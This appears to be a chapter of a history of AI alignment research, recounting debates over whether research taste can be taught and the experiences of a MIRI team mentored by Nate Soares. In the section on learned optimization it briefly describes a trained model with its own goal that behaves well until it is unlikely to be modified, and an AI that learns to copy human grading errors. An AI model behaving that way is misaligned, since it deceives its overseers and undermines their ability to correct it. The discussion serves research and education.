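Yudkowsky told Ngo many times during the debate that these ideas were hard to explain. In June 2022, Ngo said he sympathized, since many earlier listeners had been very bad at following the arguments, but he thought that someone who understood the ideas well enough to justify Yudkowsky's confidence would have found them easier to explain. He still credited Yudkowsky with excellent intuitions about the broad direction of progress. He advised people who found those intuitions compelling to spend less time defending them in the abstract and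 more time working them out in detail, for example with toy models.

Ngo's inference is not certain, since a good cyclist may be unable to explain how she balances. But anyone can see that she stays upright, and Yudkowsky had no comparable way to show that his intuitions about future AI were sound.

Some readers changed their minds a great deal. One, who had helped edit an early version of a dialogue, came to think he had spent two years supporting a community whose plans assumed Yudkowsky's arguments were false. He considered this one of the biggest mistakes of his life. Another reader of the same dialogue thought Yudkowsky was quite wrong, because GPT models showed that a system could be fairly intelligent without being an agent. A third could see why Yudkowsky's disagreement with Ngo mattered but not why his disagreement with Christiano did, since Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought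 AI companies should be far more careful.

These readers reported new opinions about how hard the problem was or which disagreements mattered. Yudkowsky wanted people who could find the difficulties themselves, and reading a debate in which he points them out is weak practice for that.

### What Yudkowsky could not train into others

Three months after the last of the logs, *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) listed 43 reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. Most concern the technology or the strategic situation, but points 39 to 41 are about the people who might solve the problem.

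In point 39 he writes that he worked this out without anyone arguing him into it, and that he finds it hard to feel hopeful about people who waited for a persuasive argument. The ability to notice lethal difficulties unprompted is, to him, "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery", and he does not know how to train it into others. He guesses that it is related to security mindset, refusing to play out scripts, and being able to work in a chaotic field.

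In point 40, Yudkowsky argues that hiring proven geniuses from other fields, even at $5 million each, would not reliably produce good alignment research. He thinks they might not do equally great work without the quick feedback that made their talent visible. They may also have chosen their fields because success there is easy to recognize, and they probably lack the ability he is looking for because it is rare. Neither they nor their funders could tell whether their work was good. He concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially if they are still in their twenties, have better odds than a random person. He would have slightly more hope in a credible promise to pay well for good work after someone has done it. Funders would then not have to predict who will succeed, but someone with good taste would still have to judge the results.

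Yudkowsky argued in point 41 that reading the list and agreeing with it could not make someone a core alignment researcher, and that a peer of his would have been able to write it from scratch. He had left it unwritten for about five years and nobody else had written it, which he took to mean that humanity still had only one person who could. He added that he had "tried really really hard to replace" himself before his health got worse.

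Yudkowsky reports that he tried to teach the skill, failed, and does not currently know how to do it. People have read these points as a broader claim that nobody can teach it.

### Security mindset

Security mindset, which MIRI's summer fellows had discussed in 2016, comes from computer security. The security expert Bruce Schneier illustrated it with a toy ant farm that came without ants, but with a card that buyers could fill in with their address to have some posted to them. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone you told it to.

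Yudkowsky uses the term for something more demanding than imagining attacks. Suppose an engineer worries that someone will steal a website's file of passwords. She can encrypt the file and limit who may open it, but then she is relying on nobody finding the key. Or she can avoid storing passwords at all, and keep only the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The site checks a password by running it through the same function and comparing the results. A thief who gets the file still does not have the passwords, so this design depends much less on the assumption that the file stays secret. In alignment, the same habit means listing everything that has to be true for an AI to be safe and distrusting any item that nobody has a positive reason to believe.

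Schneier thought this way of looking at the world was much harder to teach than technical knowledge of security, although he praised a university course that tried to teach it by having students review the security of everyday things. Students of security also find out quickly whether an attack works, and one commenter on *AGI Ruin* pointed out that most of the impressive specialities in computer security have very tight feedback loops. By the reasoning of point 40, even a brilliant security expert might therefore struggle in alignment, and people who could learn the habit by breaking into computers might have no comparable way to learn it there.

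### An argument from silence

Points 39 to 41 can support an argument in six steps, though Yudkowsky did not set it out this way.

1. Core alignment research requires people who notice lethal difficulties without prompting.
2. Someone with this ability would have written a list like *AGI Ruin*.
3. In about five years, nobody but Yudkowsky did.
4. So probably nobody else has the ability.
5. Yudkowsky tried hard to pass it on and does not know how.
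6. So neither training nor money is likely to produce many such researchers soon.

The first step is plausible for someone working alone, but a team could divide the labour. One person might be excellent at finding flaws while another is better at deciding what to build. Finding flaws is also only one part of research taste.

The second step is the weakest. Suppose ten people had the ability, and each had a 5% chance of writing such a list during those years. The chance that none of them would is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so the lack of a list would be very weak evidence that they didn't exist. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of no list would be about one in a thousand, and the lack of one would be a strong reason to doubt that the ten people existed. The argument depends on how much such people would have wanted to write a list.

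They seem not to have wanted to very much. Yudkowsky had failed several times to write a well-organized version, and published a poorly organized one because the alternative was nothing. So the one person who certainly met his standard had gone years without showing it. He acknowledged that someone else might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up clearly, though he was not hopeful.

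Fear of how others would react may also have kept people quiet. One reader had written a private list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin* that overlapped heavily with the list Christiano later published. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky replied, and asked whether people were waiting for Christiano to object first. Another reader thought Yudkowsky's posts left many people believing they should keep their ideas to themselves unless they were someone like Christiano. Someone who kept quiet for this reason could have good judgment without ever showing it in public.

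The standard is also a poor way to find out whether teaching works. A student who learned about these difficulties at a MIRI workshop would count as prompted, so the more successfully MIRI taught the difficulties, the fewer people could later discover them from scratch. It would be fairer to check whether students could find difficulties that Yudkowsky had not already described, or to look at what they went on to do without him.

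### Christiano's ten difficulties

Later in June, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) shared much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He thought that AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties. But he rejected point 41 of *AGI Ruin*. He thought the piece was mainly rhetoric or teaching material that collected points people had already made, and that other researchers had no reason to treat writing it as a priority.

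As evidence he cited ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem illustrated by Mark Xu's example of the diamond and the two cameras. He said the report described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in *AGI Ruin*. He said about half of these were also in *AGI Ruin*, and he thought the other half were, if anything, more important.

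One concerns human error. Suppose people train an AI by grading its answers and never make a mistake. "Give the true answer" and "give the answer a human would give" then fit the training data equally well. An AI that already has a good model of people can easily adapt that model to predict the grades. It will do well throughout training, then start copying human mistakes when the questions become too hard for people.

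Yudkowsky answered that he had skimmed the report and found no bulleted list of difficulties. Christiano had just written one in a long footnote, and he pointed Yudkowsky to it. He explained that the report was about one central problem. Its difficulties come up one at a time, as each proposed solution fails. So researchers can show that they notice lethal difficulties without writing anything that looks like *AGI Ruin*.

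Christiano also thought Yudkowsky's selection of important ideas mostly reflected his idiosyncratic interests. If so, the test in point 41 partly measures how closely someone agrees with Yudkowsky. Christiano was not neutral either, since he was ranking the difficulties his own organization had described above Yudkowsky's.

He proposed that Yudkowsky settle such disputes either by making his arguments explicit or by using his intuitions to make better predictions than other people. He gave the example of mathematicians, who can have excellent intuitions about whether a theorem is true, from years of proving similar ones, but go back to the rules of proof when they disagree. Christiano offered to make competing predictions. He was sceptical of Yudkowsky's feel for how science works, and mentioned that Yudkowsky had wrongly bet against the Higgs boson.

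Their disagreement about experiments matters most for teaching. Both accepted that humanity has to align the first really dangerous AI on the first try. Christiano argued that people can still learn beforehand by building small models of alignment failures and seeing which remedies work. He agreed that they would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the broadest questions. His view implies that a newcomer could develop a good deal of judgment through experiments, though probably not the judgment about which experiments resemble the real danger.

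### The dispute over *Risks from Learned Optimization*

Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, called the complaint that nobody else had written the list "ridiculously unfair". He argued that there were so many relevant thoughts to choose from that no two people would pick the same ones. He was confident that every core technical idea in the list had already appeared in published work by him, Christiano, Ngo or Garrabrant. He matched the points to earlier documents, then picked three at random and compared the passages. A reader accepted two of the three matches, with reservations, but thought the third was far from a match.

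Many of his matches came from one paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). It analyses what happens when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve a goal. Hubinger and his co-authors called this mesa-optimization. Hubinger told Filan (2021) that the name is the opposite of meta-optimization, because the extra optimizer sits one level below the expected one. Natural selection, which favours genes that spread, similarly produced people, who pursue many other things. If the trained model has a goal of its own and understands its situation, it has a reason to behave well until nobody is likely to modify it.

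Another commenter remembered the paper as "prompted", and imagined that Yudkowsky would see it as a version of his own "demons" respectable enough to publish. The history supports this, since the paper was not an independent discovery of the basic idea. LessWrong's *Mesa Optimization* traces a similar idea to a 2003 message by Wei Dai. It also lists an article on "optimization daemons" that Yudkowsky published, probably in 2016, and two posts about them that Jessica Taylor wrote while at MIRI. Garrabrant of MIRI was also one of the paper's five authors.

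That makes it poor evidence that people can find such difficulties without help, but fairly good evidence that they can learn from MIRI. Younger researchers took up an idea that had circulated there for years and analysed it well enough that Hubinger could cite the result against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had some outside input too. When the commenter questioned his account, he changed it to a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs". He named the roboticist Hans Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge among the people who had told him the subject was important.

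Then he gave Hubinger a better test, by asking for difficulties that were missing from the list. Hubinger named five off the top of his head. One of them concerns attempts to make a model safe by favouring programs that run fast. The fastest way to search for a program is not to search for the fastest program, so a quick model that runs its own search may settle on a slow program with none of the intended safety. Christiano's footnote contains much the same point. (Hubinger had worked with Christiano, so this may not be a coincidence.)

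Yudkowsky urged Hubinger to turn the five difficulties into a post and keep listing more for as long as he could, but said that his own list was meant to cover more central ones. Hubinger had shown that he could produce new difficulties on request, which is less than noticing them unprompted but much more than agreeing with those others had raised. Whether his were central enough was again a matter of taste, and the two men had no agreed way to decide it.

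### Why newcomers found the work hard to enter

Most people who wanted to do this kind of research faced more ordinary problems. In early 2022, Chris Leong, who was trying to get into agent foundations himself, wrote in *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* that he thought safety research based on machine learning was much easier to enter. Some of the obstacles he described would have made it hard for even a newcomer with good judgment to earn a living, while others made it hard to develop that judgment.

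| Obstacle | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| The knowledge has little use in industry if the attempt fails | Jobs and money |
| No ordinary job or standard degree leads into the field | Jobs and money |
| Newcomers probably need savings for 3 to 12 months | Jobs and money |
| MIRI was not running internships or its workshops for computer scientists | Both |
| MIRI published much less than before | Learning taste |
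| Nothing works like submitting a paper to expert reviewers | Both |
| Collaborators and mentors are hard to find | Learning taste |

Grants could remove most of the financial obstacles, and Leong noted that AI safety had plenty of money at the time. MIRI was so well funded that it had skipped its yearly fundraiser. But a newcomer on a grant would still have few people to learn from. Applicants also had to convince a funder that their work was promising, and Leong suspected that general AI safety programmes might not be able to judge this kind of research.

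A commenter replied that most of these obstacles came from the work itself, because nobody knew the right concepts, skills or standards for it, and most people doing it thought most of the others were going about it wrongly. MIRI's internships and workshops had not produced many new theorists. He argued that if newcomers no longer had to find their own way into the field, it would stop selecting people who could work out their own direction in research.

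This is a reason to make people choose their own problems, but not to make them cover their own living costs. Leong answered that some of the obstacles mainly selected for people who had savings or happened to live near San Francisco. He suggested borrowing from philosophy, where students read many conflicting views in the hope that some will inspire them even if none is right. The commenter agreed that the problem was worth working on, but doubted that anything like a standard course would solve it. As far as he knew, nobody had ever trained people at scale to build new paradigms.

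Another commenter thought MIRI should set up a long, in-person programme of study, something like a doctoral apprenticeship. He had suggested this to people at MIRI and found little interest. He was not sure why, but his guesses included that they disliked academic ways, preferred to hire a few people with a proven record, and felt that educating anyone else would take too much time and energy.

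## The team Nate Soares mentored, 2022 to 2023

In September 2022 three junior researchers, Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa, started a year of theoretical work at MIRI with Nate Soares as a loose mentor. The arrangement was closer to an apprenticeship than any of MIRI's workshops had been. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. Barnett had a master's degree in physics. None of the others had more than a year and a half of research experience, and many had only done MATS.

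As the year ended, Kwa discussed how it had gone in an interview, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023; Bird Concept and Raemon are the interviewers' forum names). Gillen, Barnett and Hebbar added their own accounts, and Soares replied. Together these are the most detailed public record of what people learned by working with a senior MIRI researcher.

### Four hours a day, one week in six

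As Soares remembers it, Hebbar asked him about some attempts to think through a danger that Soares had described. Soares found the arguments unconvincing but more concrete than most. Hebbar then suggested that Soares mentor him and some friends. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his attention, so they settled for intermittent attention, which he called a "sad/grudging shot".

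Soares gave Hebbar a budget to hire other people and did not originally plan to work with them. But Hebbar would ask whether one of them could join a call, and over some months Soares ended up sitting in a room with the whole team, giving feedback on everyone's work.

For one week in every six, the team talked to Soares for about four hours a day. If these were five-day weeks, that is 20 hours every six weeks, or an average of 3 hours and 20 minutes a week. Over a year it comes to about 170 hours, more than three times as much as a one-hour weekly meeting would provide. (A comment apparently by Kwa, in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*, puts the total at over 200.)

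The team therefore had plenty of Soares's time, but at long intervals. Someone who started on a mistaken approach the Monday after a visit could pursue it for five weeks before Soares saw the result. With weekly meetings, the delay would have been a week at most. The team could also send him text messages, but this was less useful. Kwa thought a short meeting every week would have been better, but Soares said that would be more of a burden for him.

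The team first aimed to explain the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for one way he expects AI development to go wrong. At some point, an AI's abilities may extend to many new areas while whatever kept its behaviour safe in the old ones does not. Kwa describes this as an observation that abilities sometimes carry over further than alignment does, and a claim that practical designs for very capable AI will probably meet the conditions for this to happen. He doesn't think it is a well-defined failure. One of the conditions is that only a shallow overseer keeps the AI aligned.

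Barnett remembers that the team hoped to write a paper about the sharp left turn that would be the equivalent of Hubinger's on learned optimization. They asked how the sharp left turn would break various alignment plans and how to get around the failures. Later they tried to understand Soares's view of the problem. He seemed to believe that people could not see the failures without understanding cognition, so the project became an attempt to understand idealized forms of goal-directed thinking. They never wrote the paper. They usually examined a problem for a few days to a few months, then dropped it when they realized that it was intractable or not what they wanted.

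### Two intuitions in tension

Soares taught the team a method for deconfusion. A researcher starts with one intuition that something is possible and another that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the two intuitions no longer conflict.

In one exercise, the team considered free will. Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work without swerving, and feels that swerving was possible. But if the universe is deterministic, Asher could not have swerved.

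To Kwa, this felt like an unexciting confusion about the word "could". He later explained how that reaction can end the exercise too early. "Could" may mean that Asher feels able to swerve, or that he does swerve if one runs the universe forward. A person can pick one definition and declare that side the winner, or say that each side is right under its own definition and stop there. Either response loses the tension between the two intuitions, and Kwa compared the result to arguing about whether a taco is a sandwich. The researcher is supposed to hold on to both intuitions long enough to work out what each assumes.

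A reader suggested that Kwa needed a third meaning, in which Asher could have swerved counterfactually. This raises a question in agent foundations, because we need the theory missing from the five-and-ten problem to say what would have happened if a deterministic agent had acted differently.

Kwa guessed that MIRI's work on decision theory might have begun with a similar tension. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a second box, which contains a thousand dollars. Whatever the predictor has done, you get a thousand dollars more by taking both. But people who take both nearly always find the closed box empty. The intuition that a rational person follows sensible principles, such as taking an option that is better in every case, conflicts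 with the intuition that a rational person shouldn't predictably end up poorer. Kwa thought one could resolve this by deciding that doing well matters more than following principles that merely look rational. He did not endorse the resulting theory, which nobody had fully formalized.

He found a puzzle about rockets more exciting. An engine that burns hydrogen gets the most energy from each kilogram of propellant when it mixes eight kilograms of oxygen with every kilogram of hydrogen, because then neither is left over. Yet adding extra hydrogen can make the exhaust faster, even though each kilogram of propellant then releases less energy.

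A reader worked through the puzzle's numbers. With four kilograms of oxygen for each kilogram of hydrogen, the same mass of propellant releases about 10% less energy but produces 80% more molecules, so the average molecule is much lighter. Exhaust speed rises with the square root of temperature divided by molecular weight. The eight-to-one mixture also burns so hot that some of the water breaks apart, which wastes energy. The reader roughly estimated exhaust speeds of 4,600 metres per second with the extra hydrogen and 3,800 without it.

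The method worked well here because other people had already measured the energies and derived the formulas. Kwa thought this second step, examining the intuitions, was basically normal research, but harder in agent foundations because researchers have few examples of the systems they are trying to study.

By the end of the year he felt much more competent at that step. But he never learned to generate a promising pair of intuitions, and he did not know how Soares did it. When others on the team tried to share their intuitions, he found them either dumb or inscrutable. Hebbar similarly said that working on an informal problem depends on having a particular intuition, so one person may understand the problem well enough to work on it and still be unable to pass on that understanding. This is close to Polanyi's description of seeing a good problem.

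Kwa had heard that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley, had used something like the same method to study how a machine could infer what people want from what they do. Theorems show that this is impossible in general. For example, someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and play well. In practice, though, people can often tell what someone wants by watching. The Berkeley group soon moved on to ordinary theory and experiments, but Kwa said of his own team, "At MIRI we never got there." He guessed that the Berkeley problem was simpler.

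### From a Bayes net to an agent that plans ahead

Gillen described one piece of work he considered fairly typical, in which he wanted the simplest possible agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. The diamond-making program faces the same difficulty when it discovers protons, because its goal refers only to atoms.

One model he started with was an agent that represented the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which directly influence which, and with what probabilities. Suppose one variable is whether a diamond is in a vault and another is whether the alarm rings. When the agent learns how the alarm works, it can replace that part of the diagram with a detailed model of the sensors and wires. The diamond variable stays in place, so a goal defined in terms of it keeps its meaning. The brute-force method treats every program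 as a completely separate hypothesis, so the hypotheses share no variable for the goal to refer to. Gillen said the Bayes net helped only sometimes. It presumably wouldn't help if the agent had to revise its idea of a diamond.

Barnett then pointed out that the agent didn't seem able to plan to acquire evidence. A made-up case shows how this can happen. A diamond is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the agent may take one box. Looking inside first reduces the agent's payoff by a tenth of a diamond.

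| Plan | Expected diamonds, minus the cost |
|---|---|
| Take the left box | 0.5 |
| Look, then take the left box | 0.4 |
| Look, then take the box with the diamond | 0.9 |

If the agent compares only fixed lists of actions, it never considers the third plan, so it never looks. To see why looking is worthwhile, it has to consider that it will learn something and use it to choose what to do next. In a case this small, a designer could add the third plan to the list. A complicated world has far too many such plans to list, so the agent has to predict what it will decide once it has looked.

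The next version of Gillen's agent therefore had to model itself planning in the future. To do that, it had to reason about a planner that knew more than it did, a problem MIRI had long studied under the name Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge. It also needed sensible expectations about conclusions it had not worked out yet, which is the subject of logical induction. Gillen reached both topics unintentionally, by repeatedly proposing a repair, working through what it implied in a concrete case and seeing where it broke. He patched a few of the problems and left many unsolved. None of his insights was new to other people, but he came away with much more respect for MIRI's earlier work.

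He found it hardest to make a model concrete. A flaw usually felt small and easy to patch until he tried to patch it in a tiny version of the problem. The model had to be simple enough to work through on paper and still capture the intuition he cared about. He thought he would have done better with a bigger mental library of toy models, much like the library of scenarios recommended in the outline for MIRI's first summer programme.

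Gillen's experience is good evidence that people can learn to see why a problem matters. Anyone can read in MIRI's agenda that it is important for an agent to reason about its successors, but Gillen ran into the question while trying to do something else. He also got rare feedback on his choice of problem, since MIRI's researchers had found the same question important. But his colleagues and mentor may have steered him towards it, and he could only learn from this that his judgment had come to resemble MIRI's, not whether MIRI was right.

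### Four verdicts

Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with what the team produced and found the research frustrating. He did learn to think more concretely about cognition, which he called the main skill Soares was trying to teach. He also felt he understood the alignment problem much better than a year before, but he could not be sure how much of this came from MIRI, because the whole field had more concrete research directions by then. He thought he had learned very little from the several directions the team had abandoned as intractable or irrelevant. He now wanted projects with better feedback.

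Kwa also came to doubt that the first stage of deconfusion was worth much investment. He argued that John von Neumann got as far as reasoning, in the 1940s and 1950s, that living things must store hereditary information digitally, but that scientists needed X-ray images to find the structure of DNA. A reader answered that Erwin Schrödinger had predicted in 1944 that the hereditary molecule would be an "aperiodic crystal", stable but not repetitive, and that this guided the people who found the structure. Kwa accepted that theory matters more in the early phase of a science. They disagreed partly about whether AI is still in that phase.

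Gillen called the project a failure if judged by whether it solved any part of alignment. But he had learned more in the previous six months than at any other time in his life, and he described his experience as strongly positive. He particularly valued the last few months, when Soares pointed out where the team's research was going wrong and taught them to recognize similar mistakes. Gillen estimated that communication problems had made the project take about twice as long.

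**Barnett** placed himself between the two. He was disappointed by the lack of progress but thought he had learned things that would be hard to learn elsewhere. He could now partly imagine how Soares would look at a proposal and see why it would fail. Around June 2023 he felt "something of a step change", when the team finally understood what Soares wanted and started trying to learn specific research methods, but he thought it was too late by then. He said he would probably still choose to join the project.

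In a short note, Hebbar said he was still working on a direction he had started around the end of June, and was sure this work wouldn't have happened without Soares's mentorship. The problem was far from formally defined, but it felt concrete enough to him. He thought he was more comfortable than Kwa with open-ended problems.

Lucassen and Larsen did not add accounts, so two of the six verdicts are missing. In the other four, much of what went well came in the last few months, including Barnett's change, Hebbar's new direction and the feedback Gillen valued. Kwa had gone down to quarter time after March, and he noted that Gillen and Hebbar had more meetings with Soares, so he may have missed the best part of the teaching. But he cut his hours because the project was not producing enough concrete problems, and people who got on well with the method were more likely to stay for the later months.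 Gillen also joined after the others had learned how to work with Soares and could warn him about the difficulties.

Barnett mainly learned to spot the flaw in a proposal. Kwa and Gillen describe getting better at making ideas concrete, which helps in judging an approach. Hebbar still believed in the direction he had chosen, and Gillen had two recent research problems that seemed promising to him, but it was too early to know whether either was right.

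### Whose hopes the team was following

Barnett said the team often lost months on things that Soares did not consider promising. He said Soares later seemed to think that understanding cognition had been the goal from the beginning, but Barnett did not remember it that way. He guessed that Soares either wanted to test whether the team had the research taste to find good directions on their own, or thought that telling people what to do goes badly. He considered such a test partly fair but wished Soares had told them about it.

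A mentor who withholds his opinion can find out what students would choose by themselves. But the students can't learn from comparing their choices with his opinion until they hear it, and here they waited months. If students followed Neel Nanda's advice to guess a mentor's answer before hearing it, the mentor would learn the same thing within minutes, and the students would get his answer too.

Kwa and Soares misunderstood each other when Kwa looked for something more concrete to work on. He asked Soares what research he would approve of outside the main direction, and they came up with two ideas. One was to build a system whose workings people can inspect and have it solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. (In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to work out what is too big.) The other was to understand how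 neural networks transfer style. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress. When he went back for advice, Soares said he was not very excited about either idea and had only meant that they might not be useless if Kwa was excited about them.

Soares remembers Kwa asking how he could learn these abstract skills by studying a small language model. Soares recalls replying that he did not see how, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he had something to learn. Part of what Soares wanted to teach was "a method of following your own curiosity and learning from the results". MIRI's field guide had given newcomers similar advice. Soares says Kwa tried the project and reported that it felt fake.

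Soares also objected that his own hopes were not supposed to be driving the project. But Kwa said that understanding Soares's research style and betting on it had been "the entire point", and that without Soares the team would have been no different from any other junior researchers. Soares thought he was advising people on their own project, while Kwa, at least, thought he was there to absorb Soares's judgment. Someone who expected that could easily hear "go ahead if it interests you" as approval.

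### The models Soares kept to himself

Soares did not tell the team most of his specific ideas about how minds work, because he thought they were close to insights that could make AI more capable. According to Kwa, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them but believed that good researchers could manage without them, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. Kwa thought the project would probably have gone better with full access, though he was not sure. This is a serious loss for someone trying to learn research taste, because a student who hears that his mentor considers a direction hopeless, but doesn't know the model behind that opinion, has trouble predicting what the mentor will think of the next one.

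MIRI's 2018 policy of keeping new results private was meant to help its researchers talk freely among themselves, but in this team some of the most important ideas stayed with one person. The other members could share their own ideas outside, but needed Soares's approval to share those that came from him. Because they were trying to absorb his way of thinking, they had trouble telling his ideas from their own. Sharing anything would have required a long discussion of which insights it came from, which Kwa said discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares remembered a looser agreement, in which the team followed Hebbar's judgment about privacy rather than his own.

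The worry was that Soares's way of thinking might spread from alignment researchers to companies such as OpenAI and speed up their work. In a later comment, a member of the team, apparently Kwa, roughly estimated this risk. He gave a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful for building AI. If it was, he gave a 15% chance that it would spread if the team was careful, and 50% if they talked to many people without publishing. The combined risk was therefore roughly 2% to 7.5%. His earlier estimate of the chance that it was useful was 45%, which would make the risk about 7% to 22.5%. Even a small risk might not be worth taking for a team that was unlikely to achieve much. Soares said he might have ideas that could speed up AI, but he was not confident that any of them worked. Gillen thought the restrictions were basically reasonable.

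Kwa thought the team should have shared more, partly because people who are stuck have few dangerous secrets and badly need advice. Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had once helped MIRI recruit. Shlegeris pointed out enough problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for the team to expect many easy discoveries.

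They could also have got more from the literature. Some of their work concerned symbolic reasoning systems, the kind of AI that dominated before neural networks. They studied one modern descendant of the field, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, in enough detail to write one from scratch, but Kwa wished they had looked at others. Gillen agreed that they had sometimes read too little, though he had also wasted time on irrelevant papers when he should have been working on the problem.

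### Disagreeing with a mentor

Kwa said that Soares and Yudkowsky would state opinions about alignment that were far from obvious as if they were plain fact, without really explaining them. Soares also used analogies that were hard to follow. Some of the team's early proposals involved training an AI to have a property that would help with alignment. To illustrate that the AI might not learn the property well, Soares said that Kwa could be trained to predict the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and still be unable to beat grandmasters. Kwa did not find this analogy helpful.

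Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood or taken a wrong approach, and Kwa believed this taught the team to disagree with Soares less. Kwa himself disagreed with many parts of Soares's view of the world. He thought Soares could probably convince him on about a third of these disagreements, but he was too afraid to raise them all. If he was right, the team missed a good deal that it might have learned.

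In *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*, Barnett writes that Soares could answer a question with a long speech that made the person feel dumb for asking, often after interpreting the question in the least intelligent way. Barnett thought the questions often were confused, as one would expect in work meant to find out which questions make sense. By his account, the students did not reliably get the charitable hearing that MIRI's field guide asks listeners to give. He also thought that Soares had put in a lot of effort, and that Soares's view of alignment was important and very hard to learn from MIRI's published work.

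Soares described his behaviour with this team as sad and pained, and said it came from despair about whether the conversations would help. He did not remember getting frustrated with them, though he had with others, including Alex Turner, who said that one conversation in July 2022 had punctured his excitement for alignment theory. Soares later apologized to Turner. Turner also reported that a fair number of current and former MIRI employees had basically fine interactions with Soares. Gillen thought Soares had been about as respectful as Kwa, but he also considered himself unusually compatible with Soares's style, which may help explain why he learned so much.

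Soares had tried to deal with such problems by writing a communication handbook. It lists ways conversations with him can go wrong, including condescension and dismissal, and offers other ways of talking to him. A friend of his sent the team a version during the first winter, after they asked for tips. Soares recalls that nobody ever asked to use one of the alternatives, and he had more success lying on the floor in a funny hat. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, thought MIRI should set firmer limits. He could think of professors with some of the traits Kwa described, but said one with all of them would be an outlier, and that he would strongly warn students against working with such a person. He added that leaders get less useful feedback when people are afraid to cross them.

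Soares stepped down as executive director shortly before the project ended. Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's new research manager, later announced that he did not directly manage any staff and that she would manage new researchers by default. Anyone who wanted to work under him would first read accounts like these, talk to people who had worked with him, and get access to the handbook. They could start with a trial period and change managers if necessary. Thiergart said that his exceptional skills did not excuse his behaviour, but that he cared deeply about his colleagues and could make unique contributions. These changes protected new staff, but also meant that newcomers would no longer learn from Soares by default.

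### How often practice should succeed

Kwa and Gillen disagreed most directly about the lack of concrete problems. Kwa wished someone had spoon-fed the team well-defined computer science problems, although he recognized that this did not fit the project's aims. Gillen found the complaint odd because much of the skill they were learning was how to make vague problems concrete.

Kwa replied that, as a rule of thumb, people learning a skill should choose tasks at which they succeed at least half the time, and that the team was succeeding less often than that. If the aim was to get better at deconfusion, Kwa argued, they had chosen things that were too hard to deconfuse.

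According to Kwa, a research direction is useless unless it is both tractable and relevant. Suppose a beginner's ideas have a one in three chance of being tractable and, independently, a one in three chance of being relevant. Only one in nine will be both, so a team that tries a new direction every month can expect one or two successes a year. The beginner learns little from each failure, because nearly all attempts fail. Measured in bits, the unit of information theory, the result of an attempt with even odds of success provides one bit of information on average, while the result of an attempt with a one in nine chance provides about half a bit.

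Kwa's rule counts only whether an attempt succeeded, but a student who finds out why an attempt failed can learn much more. Gillen thought the team had quite a few successes at making problems concrete, even though most directions produced nothing useful. His Bayes net agent didn't solve the problem, but each version failed in a specific way that he could learn from. He also had a mentor who told him when he was going wrong. The rule therefore matters most when nobody can explain the failures, as during the five weeks between visits.

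The two views can also be combined. Students can practise making vague questions concrete with easier ones, including some that other people have already answered. Raemon suggested working out which smaller skills this step involves, then designing a curriculum for it.

Gillen's own plans were partly in line with Kwa's position. He still wanted to work on the vaguest problems in alignment, because he thought other people neglected them. But first he meant to spend a couple of months partly on similar problems that were more manageable. These included relatively easy kinds of self-reference, proofs that a method of inference is sound, and toy worlds in which he would have to specify a goal that is hard to observe. He hoped to learn how good he was at this class of problem, which would help him decide whether to give up.

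## The end of MIRI's theory team and the training that followed, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. AI had since advanced so fast that they had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of theory producing significant results in time, and they had turned to other priorities.

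MIRI's stated reason was therefore a lack of time. It did not claim that nobody could teach or learn the work, and it praised what the team had produced. Time and teachability are related, since a skill that takes five years to pass on is little use to someone who expects dangerous AI in three. But a person could accept MIRI's reason and still think research taste was quite teachable.

MIRI's leaders had first considered other arrangements, such as giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, like the research group AI Impacts.

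One reader was surprised that they had rejected the second option. MIRI was by then campaigning for a halt to frontier AI development, and the benefit of a halt is that it gives people more time for work such as alignment theory. MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. He said its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though he thought it was good on balance that the work existed. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the move, but dropped it after talking to the team and deciding that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation than in one that had lost hope in their work.

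In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) writes that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had no funding yet. MIRI's decision process, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing, and he mostly planned to.

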